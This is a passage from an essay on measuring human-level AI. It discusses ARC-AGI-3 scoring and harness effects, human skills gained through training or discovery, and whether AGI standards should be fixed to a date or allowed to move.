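| 24 | 100% | 115% | 1 of 10 |
| 30 | 64% | 100% | 2 of 10 |
| 60 | 16% | 25% | 4 of 10 |

The median covers only the players who completed the level. In this example, a median for all ten players can't be given as a number of actions, because five of them never finished. A machine that takes 60 actions does better than those five and ties with another player, but it scores only 25%. To score 100%, it has to do better than seven of the ten.

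More generally, if a share $f$ of players complete a level, the median finisher does better than about $1-f/2$ of all players. With $f=0.42$, the success rate for whole public games, the median finisher is at about the 79th percentile of all players. More people complete the early levels, so the baseline there is closer to the median of all players.

The other change in April raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Before that, one bad level could lower even an excellent player's score. If all levels counted equally, someone who needs 20% fewer actions than the baseline on half the levels and 25% more on the other half would have scored 82% before the change and would score about 90% now. A machine can also now reach a total of 100% without matching the baseline on every level, because extra credit on some levels can make up for a shortfall on others. ARC Prize estimated that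 the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's public logs that the average human tester scored 48% on this scale. OpenAI benefits from a low figure, but anyone can recalculate it from the same logs. This is the best available number for comparing a machine's score with an average participant's. It is less than half the 100% that a reader might expect from the phrase "100% solvable by humans".

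### One model, two harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory. ARC Prize published scores and costs for different amounts of reasoning, including these (with costs rounded to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's memory features | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's memory features |
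|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored much higher with its memory features and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

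OpenAI had looked into Sol's low score in July and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

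ARC Prize uses its standard harness to give every company's model the same minimal interface, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. For a comparison with people, the harness that preserves a model's reasoning therefore seems fairer, as long as its designers haven't built in strategies for these particular games. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are available to all of a company's customers, though he acknowledges that they may make models from different companies harder to compare.

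The form of the input also matters. People see the games as pictures, while the official harness sends models each frame as rows of numbers. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the numbers with images, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 47.3%, almost exactly OpenAI's estimate for the average person. The paper's full harness also lets a model look back at any earlier frame. With it, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games, compared with 40.7% under official conditions. Sol did about as well with rows of numbers once it had the harness's other features, so pictures weren't essential.

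These results come from games that anyone could study while designing a harness, so they are weaker evidence of performance on new games than Astra's results, which come from the private set. ARC Prize had seen that scores from a specialised harness can be misleading. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35.

By November, models from three companies were at or close to the maximum. In ARC Prize's table of results, GPT-6.2 has 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. The table doesn't name the harness, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the harness that preserves its reasoning.

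Much smaller systems have done well too. In ARC Prize's 2026 competition, where entries run offline, the winner on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.6%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard after nine hours on a single graphics processor. Developers built these systems for the test, so the scores partly measure the developers' ingenuity.

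### Whether Astra is better than people at these games

With its memory features and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, although ARC Prize describes it as "the median tested human". Many of the people who tried the later levels never completed them, so Astra's result is better than that description suggests.

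Even Astra's lower score, 62.7%, is above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester. The two figures come from different games, but Astra played the private ones, which are harder for people, so it probably does better than the average participant with either harness. It is less clear whether Astra does better than the best participants, since neither the score nor the 96% is a comparison with them.

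The human action counts might also have been lower under other conditions. ARC Prize paid people for finishing, not for saving actions, and a player who knew that actions counted might have thought longer before each one. The same could be true of the models, which aren't told how they are scored either. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) reports on 144 successful plays of the public games by 64 paid participants who described their thoughts aloud. These players took about 950 actions per game on average, while ARC Prize's baselines add up to about 685 per game. Part of the gap comes from comparing an average with a median, and the mix of games also differed. The participants were also told to put detailed explanations ahead of speed, which may have changed how they played.

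A system can take fewer actions than people and still cost more. Astra's run at 99.9% cost about $342 for each of the 55 games. People were paid about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. If they finish 42% of games, that is about $35 per finished game, including the $5 bonus. Most of that pays for their time, so it is a poor measure of the effort of solving the puzzle. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

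Machines may also learn the games differently from people. Liu and colleagues found that in half of the successful human plays, the player described some rule only roughly, for example saying that an enemy "follows" the player without specifying when or how far it moves. Language models did this in only 14% of their successful runs, and their notes were often numerically exact. Astra invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects and the order of its moves. But both people and models tested hypotheses and used analogies with familiar games. The action counts are evidence of how much experience a machine needs in these games, but not that it learns "like a human", the phrase that opened ARC Prize's April post.

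### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

ARC Prize considers Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Real life is much more complicated and open-ended. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. It is now considering tests of whether systems can improve themselves and come up with open-ended innovations.

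These reasons seem sound. Learning 55 small games efficiently is evidence of one important ability, but a system could do that and still be unable to run a project for a month or remember what it learned for the next one. The human data are limited in the same way, because they come from people playing games for 90 minutes and can't show how people compare with machines on longer tasks.

In April ARC Prize was more confident about what the test could show. It wrote of its human data, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." This is consistent with its caution in September if learning such games is necessary but not sufficient for AGI. In that case, the test can rule out AGI but can't confirm it. But a failure rules out AGI only if the machine failed because it lacked the ability. Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, so at least part of the gap between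 people and machines that summer came from the test conditions.

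## Allow for skills that people have not yet learned or discovered

The people who tried the ARC-AGI-3 games had at most half an hour with each one. They would presumably have done better after a month of practice, or with a technique that nobody has thought of yet. A human baseline doesn't include either kind of improvement, and it can also miss things that a few people already do well.

### How Tetris players got past level 29

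In Nintendo's 1989 home version of Tetris, the pieces fall faster as the player advances. From level 29 they drop a row every sixtieth of a second, so a piece crosses an empty board of 20 rows in a third of a second. Holding down the direction button moves it sideways at about ten columns a second, or three columns before it lands. That often isn't enough to reach the side, and for years most players regarded level 29 as the end of the game.

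Thor Aackerlund, who won Nintendo's championship in 1990, moved pieces faster by tapping the button very quickly instead of holding it. In the 2010s, players such as Koji Nishio set records with this technique, called hypertapping. Around 2020, Chris Martinez developed rolling, in which the player rests a thumb on the button and drums the fingers of the other hand on the back of the controller, so that each finger pushes the button against the thumb. At 20 presses a second, a player can move a piece six or seven columns before it lands, enough to reach either side.

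On 21 December 2023 Willis Gibson, a 13-year-old from Oklahoma who used rolling, reached level 157 of NES Tetris, and the game crashed. Until then only computer programs had got that far. People's hands and brains presumably hadn't changed much in the 34 years since the game came out.

Somebody who measured the limits of human play in 2005 could have missed three kinds of skill:

- An unmeasured skill is one that somebody already has but the testers didn't find, such as Aackerlund's tapping.
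- A learnable skill is one that people could acquire by a method somebody knows. Other players could have learned to tap like Aackerlund.
- An undiscovered skill needs a technique that nobody has thought of, as rolling did in 2005.

Unmeasured skills are part of what people can do now, while skills they could learn or have yet to discover are latent. Tetris is weak evidence about thinking, because finger speed was much of what held players back. Gibson is also an exceptional player, and most people might never get near his record.

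### A student who learned to remember 79 digits

In a digit-span test, a person hears random digits, one per second, and repeats them in order. Most adults manage about seven, and psychologists long took this as a basic limit on human thought. In May 1978 William Chase and Anders Ericsson began training a student, Steve Faloon, who started at seven. The next list was one digit longer each time he got a list right and one digit shorter each time he got one wrong. By the fourth day he could manage eight or nine, and he said he had reached his limit.

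Faloon passed ten digits on the fifth day. Chase and Ericsson (1979) explain in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* that he was a good long-distance runner and had begun to treat groups of digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he used ages for groups that couldn't be times, so he remembered 893 as the age of a very old man, 89.3 years. Seven groups of four digits would have given him a span of only 28. He got further by deciding in advance how to divide each list into groups and combine those into larger groups, so that he knew where each running time belonged.

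*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that one man's digit span was 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. His highest span was 82, while the best spans in earlier studies were around 20, according to *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982). Chase and Ericsson also tested their explanation, which was that he remembered digits by turning them into running times. When he was averaging 16, they gave him sequences that he couldn't turn into running times, and his span fell by about 20%. With sequences made up entirely of possible running times, it rose by more than 25%.

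The gain didn't carry over to letters. When Chase and Ericsson switched him to consonants after three months of practice, his span dropped to about six. They concluded that his short-term memory still held only three or four units and that he was storing the rest in long-term memory.

A sample this small can't show how many people could do the same. A second runner learned Faloon's system and reached 68 digits. A woman who invented her own system, based on dates and times of day, stopped improving at about 18 digits and quit after roughly 100 hours. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes a programme that doesn't rely on knowledge of running. Its two participants, who had average digit spans, trained on strings of 80 to 90 digits by turning them into historical dates or objects.

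### Six weeks of memory training

Competitors in memory championships often use the method of loci, in which they imagine leaving each item along a familiar route and later retrace the route in their minds to recall the items. Martin Dresler and colleagues (2017) tested 17 of these memory athletes, who recalled nearly 71 of 72 words 20 minutes after studying them. People without training averaged about 40, according to Stanford Medicine's *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections* (2017).

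The researchers then trained beginners for 30 minutes a day over six weeks, or about 20 hours. *How to super-size your memory* (British Neuroscience Association, 2017) reports that those who learned the method recalled an average of 27 words before training and about 35 more afterwards. A group that practised a memory task without the method gained about 11 words, and a group with no training gained about 7, perhaps because they had taken the test before. The method seems to account for about 24 of the 35 words gained. Four months later, the people who had learned it still recalled about 22 more words than at the start.

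A machine that recalls 50 of the 72 words would easily beat untrained people but lose to people with 20 hours of training, who recall about 62. The trainees' scores don't show that they became better at remembering conversations or where they had left their keys, because the method of loci is designed for lists.

### Learning to see with sound

Some blind people click their tongues and use the echoes to perceive objects. Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues tested whether others could learn this in *Human click-based echolocation* (2021). They trained 12 blind and 14 sighted people, aged 21 to 79, for 20 sessions of two to three hours each over ten weeks. In one task, participants stood in front of two discs, one above the other, and used clicks to decide which was larger. In another, they judged an object's orientation.

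People can get some answers right by guessing. If a guesser is right with probability $c$, and someone either perceives the answer or guesses, then a score of $p$ implies that she perceives it in a share

$$\frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

of trials. With this correction, people perceived hardly anything at first and more than half by the end:

| Task | Score from guessing | First session | Last session | First session, corrected | Last session, corrected |
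|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which disc is larger | 50% | 54% | 79% | 8% | 58% |
| Orientation | 25% | 38% | 69% | 17% | 59% |

The 54% in the first session was not reliably better than guessing, so a baseline of untrained adults would suggest that people can't judge size by echolocation. On a version of the task without clicks, people stayed at chance throughout, which indicates that they had learned to use the clicks rather than some other cue. They also cut their average time to get through simulated mazes from 119 seconds to 48 over 14 sessions.

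Three experts who had used clicks daily for more than ten years scored 91% on the disc task at a greater distance. The trained sighted people scored 84% and the blind people 74%, though the blind group was older. Three months later, all 12 blind participants said their mobility had improved, and 10 said they were more independent. These are self-reports, and no untrained group answered the same questions.

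### What Go players learned from machines

Games played by DeepMind's AlphaGo suggest that people had missed good ideas in Go despite playing it for thousands of years. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. It estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play its 37th move in the second game, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. After losing to a later version, Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

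Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, and used a strong Go program to judge the quality of each one. The quality of play changed little for decades, then improved after AlphaGo. Players also made more novel moves, and they tended to make better decisions in games with more novelty.

Timing alone doesn't prove that they learned from machines, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that strengthens the case. Players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. The army players may also have had less time to practise. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that players improve by seeing how a program reasons about a position.

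Go players may have started to change how they play before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fate of each part of the board depends on the other parts in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" was stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Go programs weaker than AlphaGo already existed when the rise began. But tension measures style more than strength, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games.

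The improvement is also small compared with what the machines can do. *Computers and chess masters* reports a study in which the quality of decisions rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off, with larger gains among younger players. No human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, whereas AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. If the ratings are taken literally, the best human would win about one game in 1,600.

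### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess champions

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach people specific ideas found by AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. The first requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates.

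Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the remaining ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

All four grandmasters improved, but four is a small sample, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped test this. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, and nobody tested whether the grandmasters went on to win more games. Because of the filtering, the results are also little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's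 knowledge people could learn.

### A strategy that 1 person in 600 found

In chess and Go, people might have found the same ideas by themselves. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) used a new game to measure directly whether people would find a strategy by themselves. Players choose ten moves through a network in which each link adds or subtracts points. The best strategy is to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. The researchers designed the networks so that people's dislike of losses would keep them from finding this strategy.

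The experiment had 15 groups of people, each with five successive generations of eight, and later generations could learn from earlier ones. Only 1 of the 600 participants discovered the strategy. A machine found it in less than five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks. In another 15 groups, three such machines joined five people, but only in the first generation. In all 15, at least one person in the next generation learned the strategy, and in nine groups people were still using it in the last generation. Every network was different, so people couldn't succeed by memorizing a route.

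This shows that a strategy can be very hard for people to discover but easy for them to learn. It doesn't show how common such strategies are, because the researchers built the game around one.

### Rising and falling IQ scores

Populations can get better at a test without anyone deliberately training them. James Flynn noticed that people who took both an old and a new IQ test usually scored higher on the old one, because it was scored against an earlier sample that had done worse. In 1984 he estimated that Americans had gained 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or about three points a decade. A machine that matched the median American of 1932 would have been at about the 18th percentile in 1978. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) pooled results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found a similar rate, 2.8 points a decade, over about a century.

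Researchers disagree about whether people became more intelligent. A gain of 30 IQ points over a century would put the average person of 1900 at about 70 by later standards, a score that psychologists associate with intellectual disability. Flynn found this absurd. He pointed out that the gains were uneven. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on questions about what two things have in common, but only about 2 on arithmetic. He thought that modern life had taught people to sort things into abstract categories. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a child in 1900 might have said that dogs hunt rabbits, while a modern child would say that both are mammals.

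Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) supported part of this view with a statistical test. If only the underlying abilities had risen, people with the same ability should get the same scores on each part of a test, whichever generation they belong to. In the data they examined, those scores differed between generations. But some of the gain may still have been real, since better nutrition, health and schooling could plausibly have improved people's reasoning as well as their test scores.

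In several countries, including Norway, Denmark and Finland, scores have since fallen. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) studied Norwegian conscripts and found that scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. Both trends also appeared between brothers, so changes in which families have children, or in who immigrates, can't be the main explanation. Something in the environment must have changed, though the study doesn't establish what. This suggests that the people tested in any given year could have scored higher or lower if they had grown up in different circumstances.

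### Whether a trick counts as intelligence

A sceptic can reply that Faloon didn't become more intelligent, because the trick he learned for digits was useless for letters. Other studies support this view. In *Mnemonic-trained brain tuning to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory*, children who spent 22 days learning to turn digits into images improved their short-term memory, but the benefit generalised only to a limited extent. Thaler and Norman found in *No effect of 10-week training in click-based echolocation on auditory localization* (2021) that ten weeks of echolocation training didn't make blind people better at locating sounds in general.

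Some trained skills look less like tricks. In *Skills of divided attention* (1976), two students at Cornell practised reading short stories while writing down dictated words, in five one-hour sessions a week for about 17 weeks. In a later experiment, people who took down whole sentences while reading could recognise statements that followed from them, so they must have understood what they wrote rather than writing it automatically. *Dividing attention without alternation or automaticity* (1980) concludes that people's ability to divide attention is limited more by their skill than by any fixed pool of mental resources. Ericsson and Charness (1994) write in *Expert Performance* that people can acquire skills that "circumvent basic limits" on working memory.

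The sceptic is right that training can make a score misleading. Digit span appears in many intelligence tests because, among people who haven't practised it, those with longer spans tend to do better on other tasks too. After 230 hours of practice, Faloon's span no longer indicated how well he would do on other tasks. Nor does a machine's benchmark score if its makers have trained it on similar questions. A benchmark that doesn't count Faloon's span as evidence of good general memory shouldn't count such a machine's score as evidence of general ability either.

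But the objection doesn't apply to a claim about the task itself. Faloon is a counterexample to the claim that people can't remember 50 random digits, whatever method he uses. The schoolbook method of multiplication is also a trick, and it doesn't enlarge anyone's memory, yet we say that people who use it can multiply. Much of human ability consists of such methods. And if intelligence includes the ability to acquire new skills, Faloon's invention of his system in five days may be better evidence of his intelligence than the 79 digits he eventually reached.

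### Which unseen skills can be estimated

Researchers can estimate how common an unmeasured skill is by testing more people. If a share $p$ of the population has the skill, the probability that nobody in a random sample of $n$ does is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Even if none of 300 randomly chosen people can do something, up to about 1% of the population might be able to, which is tens of millions of adults worldwide. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare skills, so it is better to look for people who say they have them, as Norman and colleagues did with expert echolocators. This can show that a skill exists, but not how many people have it.

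Estimating how well people could learn a skill requires a training experiment. Researchers choose a method and a number of hours, randomly assign people to learn the skill or do something else, and compare how much each group improves, as in the study of memory training. The results should include people who give up. Even then, the estimate is a lower bound, since a better teacher or a longer course might achieve more. Extrapolating from the learning curve is unreliable. Faloon's curve had flattened by the fourth day, and nothing in it predicted that he would improve by remembering digits as running times.

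A benchmark's author also can't add up such results across tasks. Twenty hours of training may double someone's score on one task, but training one person that long on each of 1,000 tasks would take ten years of full-time work. Training different people for different tasks would again give a composite of many people.

Researchers can't sample people who have an undiscovered skill or train anyone in it. Past records show that large improvements can come long after a task seems exhausted, but researchers can't use them to predict the next one. A more direct approach is possible when a machine does something better than any person. Researchers can show people the machine's solutions and test whether they learn from them, as Brinkmann and colleagues and Schut and colleagues did. If people learn the skill, researchers can then measure it, but a failure is ambiguous because people might have learned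 from a better explanation. Researchers can't estimate skills that neither people nor machines have found, except where the task itself sets a limit, such as a maximum score of 72 words out of 72.

An author can truthfully report that nobody in a sample of 300 could do a task after 20 hours of training with the best known method. To claim that no human could do it, she would need to explain why no amount of training and no new technique could make it possible.

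## Fix the standard in time or let it move

If AGI means matching everything humans can do, nobody can write the complete list of tasks. Testers can't record all the skills of eight billion people, and the list would be out of date as soon as somebody invented a technique like rolling in Tetris or learned a new idea from a Go program. Testers could fix the list instead, but before long it would no longer describe what people can do. A list fixed in 2005 would probably have treated level 29 of Tetris as the limit of human play, which players had far exceeded by 2023.

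The earlier formula for a machine's percentile can show this if the population has a date. Let $H_t$ be the population in year $t$. The claim is then

$$F_{H_t}(s)\ge q,$$

where $s$ is the machine's score on the named tasks. A static definition keeps the same year and tasks forever. A moving definition uses the current year, so a machine can pass now and fail in ten years with the same score.

### Why superintelligence needs a date

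Genewein and colleagues had to address this problem because they define both AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) by comparison with people. They place AGI at roughly the median individual performance of today's humans on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the "competent" level in *Levels of AGI*, though that level refers to the median skilled adult.

For ASI, they imagine groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, each group working on a single problem for ten years with the technology, textbooks and other culture of 2010. An ASI has to outperform such groups reliably on virtually all tasks, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. For a group of 20,000 experts, that means surpassing the results of 200,000 person-years of work in about a year.

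The standard includes a date because it would otherwise rise as better technology and education make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and having it do the task. If its work counted as theirs, no machine could ever be superhuman.

The same problem arises on a small scale. If a machine scores 70 on a test and the people in the human baseline may use it, anyone can copy its answers and score 70 too. The machine can't beat a person who does this, however good it is. Whoever sets a baseline therefore has to state which tools people had, and must exclude the machine under test.

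The standard needs a time limit as well as a date, because a group of experts that started with 2010 technology might still build an ASI if it had a century. Genewein and colleagues think ten years would be too short to build one, and they are probably right, since the whole world didn't manage it between 2010 and 2020. A ten-year limit would be riskier with a 2026 start. Legg, a co-author, has given minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If it did, the experts could have its help for most of the decade.

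Researchers can test a sample of today's adults, but they can't assemble 20,000 experts and take away everything invented since 2010. Old unsolved problems are a partial substitute. Mathematicians had tried for decades to settle the Navier–Stokes problem before OpenAI's model did, so on that problem the model outdid a research field. But that field was probably much smaller than the definition requires, and the definition also requires the model to outdo humans on virtually all tasks.

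Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition without a date, "human obsolescence", which a system meets if it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. A system that scores 80 alone and 95 with their help would fail. The researchers prefer the definition with a date, partly because human obsolescence could be a much higher bar if people can greatly amplify their abilities with AI. They also worry that readers will take the name too literally, because people would still be needed for an ASI to produce work that people find worthwhile.

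### Five ways to handle change

An author can fix the standard by comparing machines with the people of a given year, such as the adults of 2026. The representative sample that Burnell and colleagues propose would serve this purpose if testers recorded the year of testing. If a machine outscores the median adult of 2026, that will still be true in 2050. But adding tasks later is difficult, because nobody can give a task invented in 2036 to the adults of 2026. Even the same people will have aged and learned things by then. Testers could prepare by collecting human results on many more tasks than they need and keeping some of the tasks secret.

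A fixed task list is simpler because the questions and pass mark never change. Results from different years are easy to compare, but the questions may leak, and people may stop doing some of the tasks and take up others.

With periodic renorming, researchers test a fresh sample of people every ten years or so and reset the scale to that sample's results. They keep some questions from the old test to link the two scales.

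ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition has no list of skills to update. If people invent a skill in 2036, a machine that can learn it as quickly as they do still qualifies. Testers still need new tasks, because they can only measure learning on something unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between current AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target". To check that each of the benchmark's games was new, its designers asked whether a single program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If the separate programs had 400 and 600 lines, and one program of 500 lines solved both games, the games were probably too similar.

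How efficiently people learn also changes over time. Steve Faloon had to invent his system for remembering digits, while the second runner could learn it from the start. Even a standard based on learning therefore has to specify a date.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) repeats François Chollet's rule for recognising the end of this process: AGI will be here when creating tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI" becomes impossible. But designers who can't think of such a task may only have run out of ideas. If they write 300 new tasks that people find easy, and the AI can do all of them, then tasks that are hard for the AI probably make up at most about 1% of the easy tasks those designers would write, but another team might still find one quickly.

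The last option is an open standard that covers anything people ever come to do. Genewein and colleagues suggest one version, in which a measure of intelligence could be limited to tasks of "current and future human interest". One failure would refute the claim that a machine meets this standard, but no number of successes could confirm it, because nobody knows what the future tasks will be.

### How renorming changes a machine's rank

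Suppose a machine matched the average person on an IQ test in 1970, which gave it a score of 100. If people then gained 3 points a decade, roughly the rate Flynn found, its score on the norms of 2020 would be

$$100-3\times5=85.$$

IQ scales have a standard deviation of 15, so the machine is now one standard deviation below the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the share of people below it is

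$$\Phi\left(\frac{85-100}{15}\right)=\Phi(-1)\approx16\%,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations from the mean.

| Year of the norms | Machine's score | Machine's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 100 | 50th |
| 1980 | 97 | 42nd |
| 1990 | 94 | 34th |
| 2000 | 91 | 27th |
| 2010 | 88 | 21st |
| 2020 | 85 | 16th |

The machine gives exactly the same answers throughout.

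Questions shared by the old and new tests can be used to measure how much people improved. The average score can't, because each renorming resets it to 100. Suppose the 1970 sample got 20 of 40 shared questions right on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and the 2020 sample gets 26. People have gained one standard deviation, or 15 points, so adding 15 to a score on the new scale gives the score on the old one.

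The result depends on which questions the tests share. Flynn reported that American children gained 24 points between 1947 and 2002 on questions about what two things have in common, but only 2 points on arithmetic. A machine that matched the average child of 1947 would therefore have fallen to the 5th percentile by 2002 if researchers linked the tests through the first kind of question, but only to the 45th if they used arithmetic. Linking each ability separately would be better.

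Genewein and colleagues recommend a related method, benchmark stitching, for comparing AI models tested on different benchmarks. Models tested on several of the benchmarks link them, much as shared questions link tests. This puts the models on a common scale, but it doesn't show how they compare with people unless people took the benchmarks too.

Renorming can also raise a machine's percentile. IQ scores have fallen in Norway and some other countries, and a machine just below the median there could have risen above it without improving. If people stopped practising a skill because AI did it for them, and researchers then tested them without AI, a machine could reach the human level because people had got worse. Reporting the machine's percentile on both the original and the current norms would show when this had happened.

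### Three ways people might improve

Suppose the median adult of 2026 scores 60 on a test and a machine scores 70. By 2036 the median adult scores 80, and the machine hasn't changed. People may have discovered a better technique, or learned it from a second machine. Or they may score 80 only while using an AI system, and still score 60 without it. The machine's result depends on the standard:

| Standard | People discover a technique | People learn it from a machine | People improve only while using AI |
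|---|---|---|---|
| Adults of 2026 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Fixed list with a pass mark of 60 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Norms of 2036 | Fails | Fails | Passes if people are tested without AI |
| Acquiring any human skill | Passes if it can learn the technique as efficiently as people | The same | Depends on whether using AI counts as a human skill |
| Anything people ever do | Fails | Fails | Depends on whether the aided work counts as theirs |

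The first two standards give the same results here because the test is old. Neither works well if people invent an entirely new task, because the fixed list leaves it out and nobody can find out how the adults of 2026 would have done on it.

Whether people discover the technique or learn it from a machine seems to make no difference to any standard. In the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, most groups kept using the machines' strategy generations after the machines were gone. The skill was theirs by then, just as multiplication belongs to a child who learned it from a teacher. The source of a skill matters only for claims about who can make discoveries.

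Testers can recognise the third case by taking the AI away and repeating the test. But even a dated standard leaves a choice about tools, since adults in 2026 already have chatbots. Burnell and colleagues would give people and the machine the same tools, so in this example the machine could also consult the AI system. That is fair, but it would compare a person with AI to a machine with AI. A comparison with people who have no AI is easier to interpret when the claim is that a machine alone matches human intelligence.

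The population of a fixed date seems the best basis for claiming that a machine has matched people, because the machine shouldn't lose that status when somebody invents a new technique. But an employer choosing between a machine and an applicant in 2036 needs the norms of 2036, measured with whatever tools the applicant would use at work. Neither standard measures whether the machine can learn new skills, so a separate test of learning is worth adding to both.

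### Whether "human-level intelligence" contradicts itself

An online forum post argues that "human-level intelligence" is incoherent and that no amount of care could define it. The argument starts from set theory, where mathematicians once assumed that any property defines a set. Bertrand Russell then considered the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. If this set contains itself, then by definition it doesn't, and if it doesn't, then it does. Mathematicians escaped the contradiction by allowing a property only to select members from a set they already had. In symbols, they replaced

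$$\{x \mid P(x)\}\quad\text{with}\quad\{x\in A \mid P(x)\}.$$

The post compares human intelligence to the "set of all sets". People can solve problems, think about how they solve them, and then think about that thinking. Each act of reflection adds a new ability, so any list of human abilities leaves out the ability to go beyond the list. The post concludes that debating when machines will reach the human level is like debating the value of 1/0, which is undefined.

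The list may well be impossible to complete, but this doesn't make the concept incoherent. *How high the sky?* (Wright, 2018) discusses Michael Dummett's idea of an indefinitely extensible concept, in which any definite collection of examples can be used to produce another example outside it. Any finite list of whole numbers can be extended in this way. If the list is 3, 8 and 20, adding one to the largest gives 21, which isn't on the list. "Whole number" is still a clear concept, because we can tell that 21 is one and can prove things about all of them.

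Russell's set is different because assuming it exists leads to a contradiction. Thinking about how one multiplies is one more skill, and an author can add it to the list without contradiction.

A weaker version of the argument does seem right. As Wright explains, Dummett thought that a statement about everything covered by such a concept might be neither true nor false, unless the rule that generates the examples settles it. For example, the rule for whole numbers settles that each has a successor. We know of no such rule for future human skills, so the claim that a machine can do anything people will ever do may be neither true nor false today. This is a good reason to reject the open standard.

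A standard fixed at 2026 avoids the problem, because skills that people acquire later can't change what they could do then. Nobody can list everything people could do in 2026 either, but testers can sample those skills without a complete list, just as an ecologist can estimate what share of a forest's insects are beetles without naming every insect.

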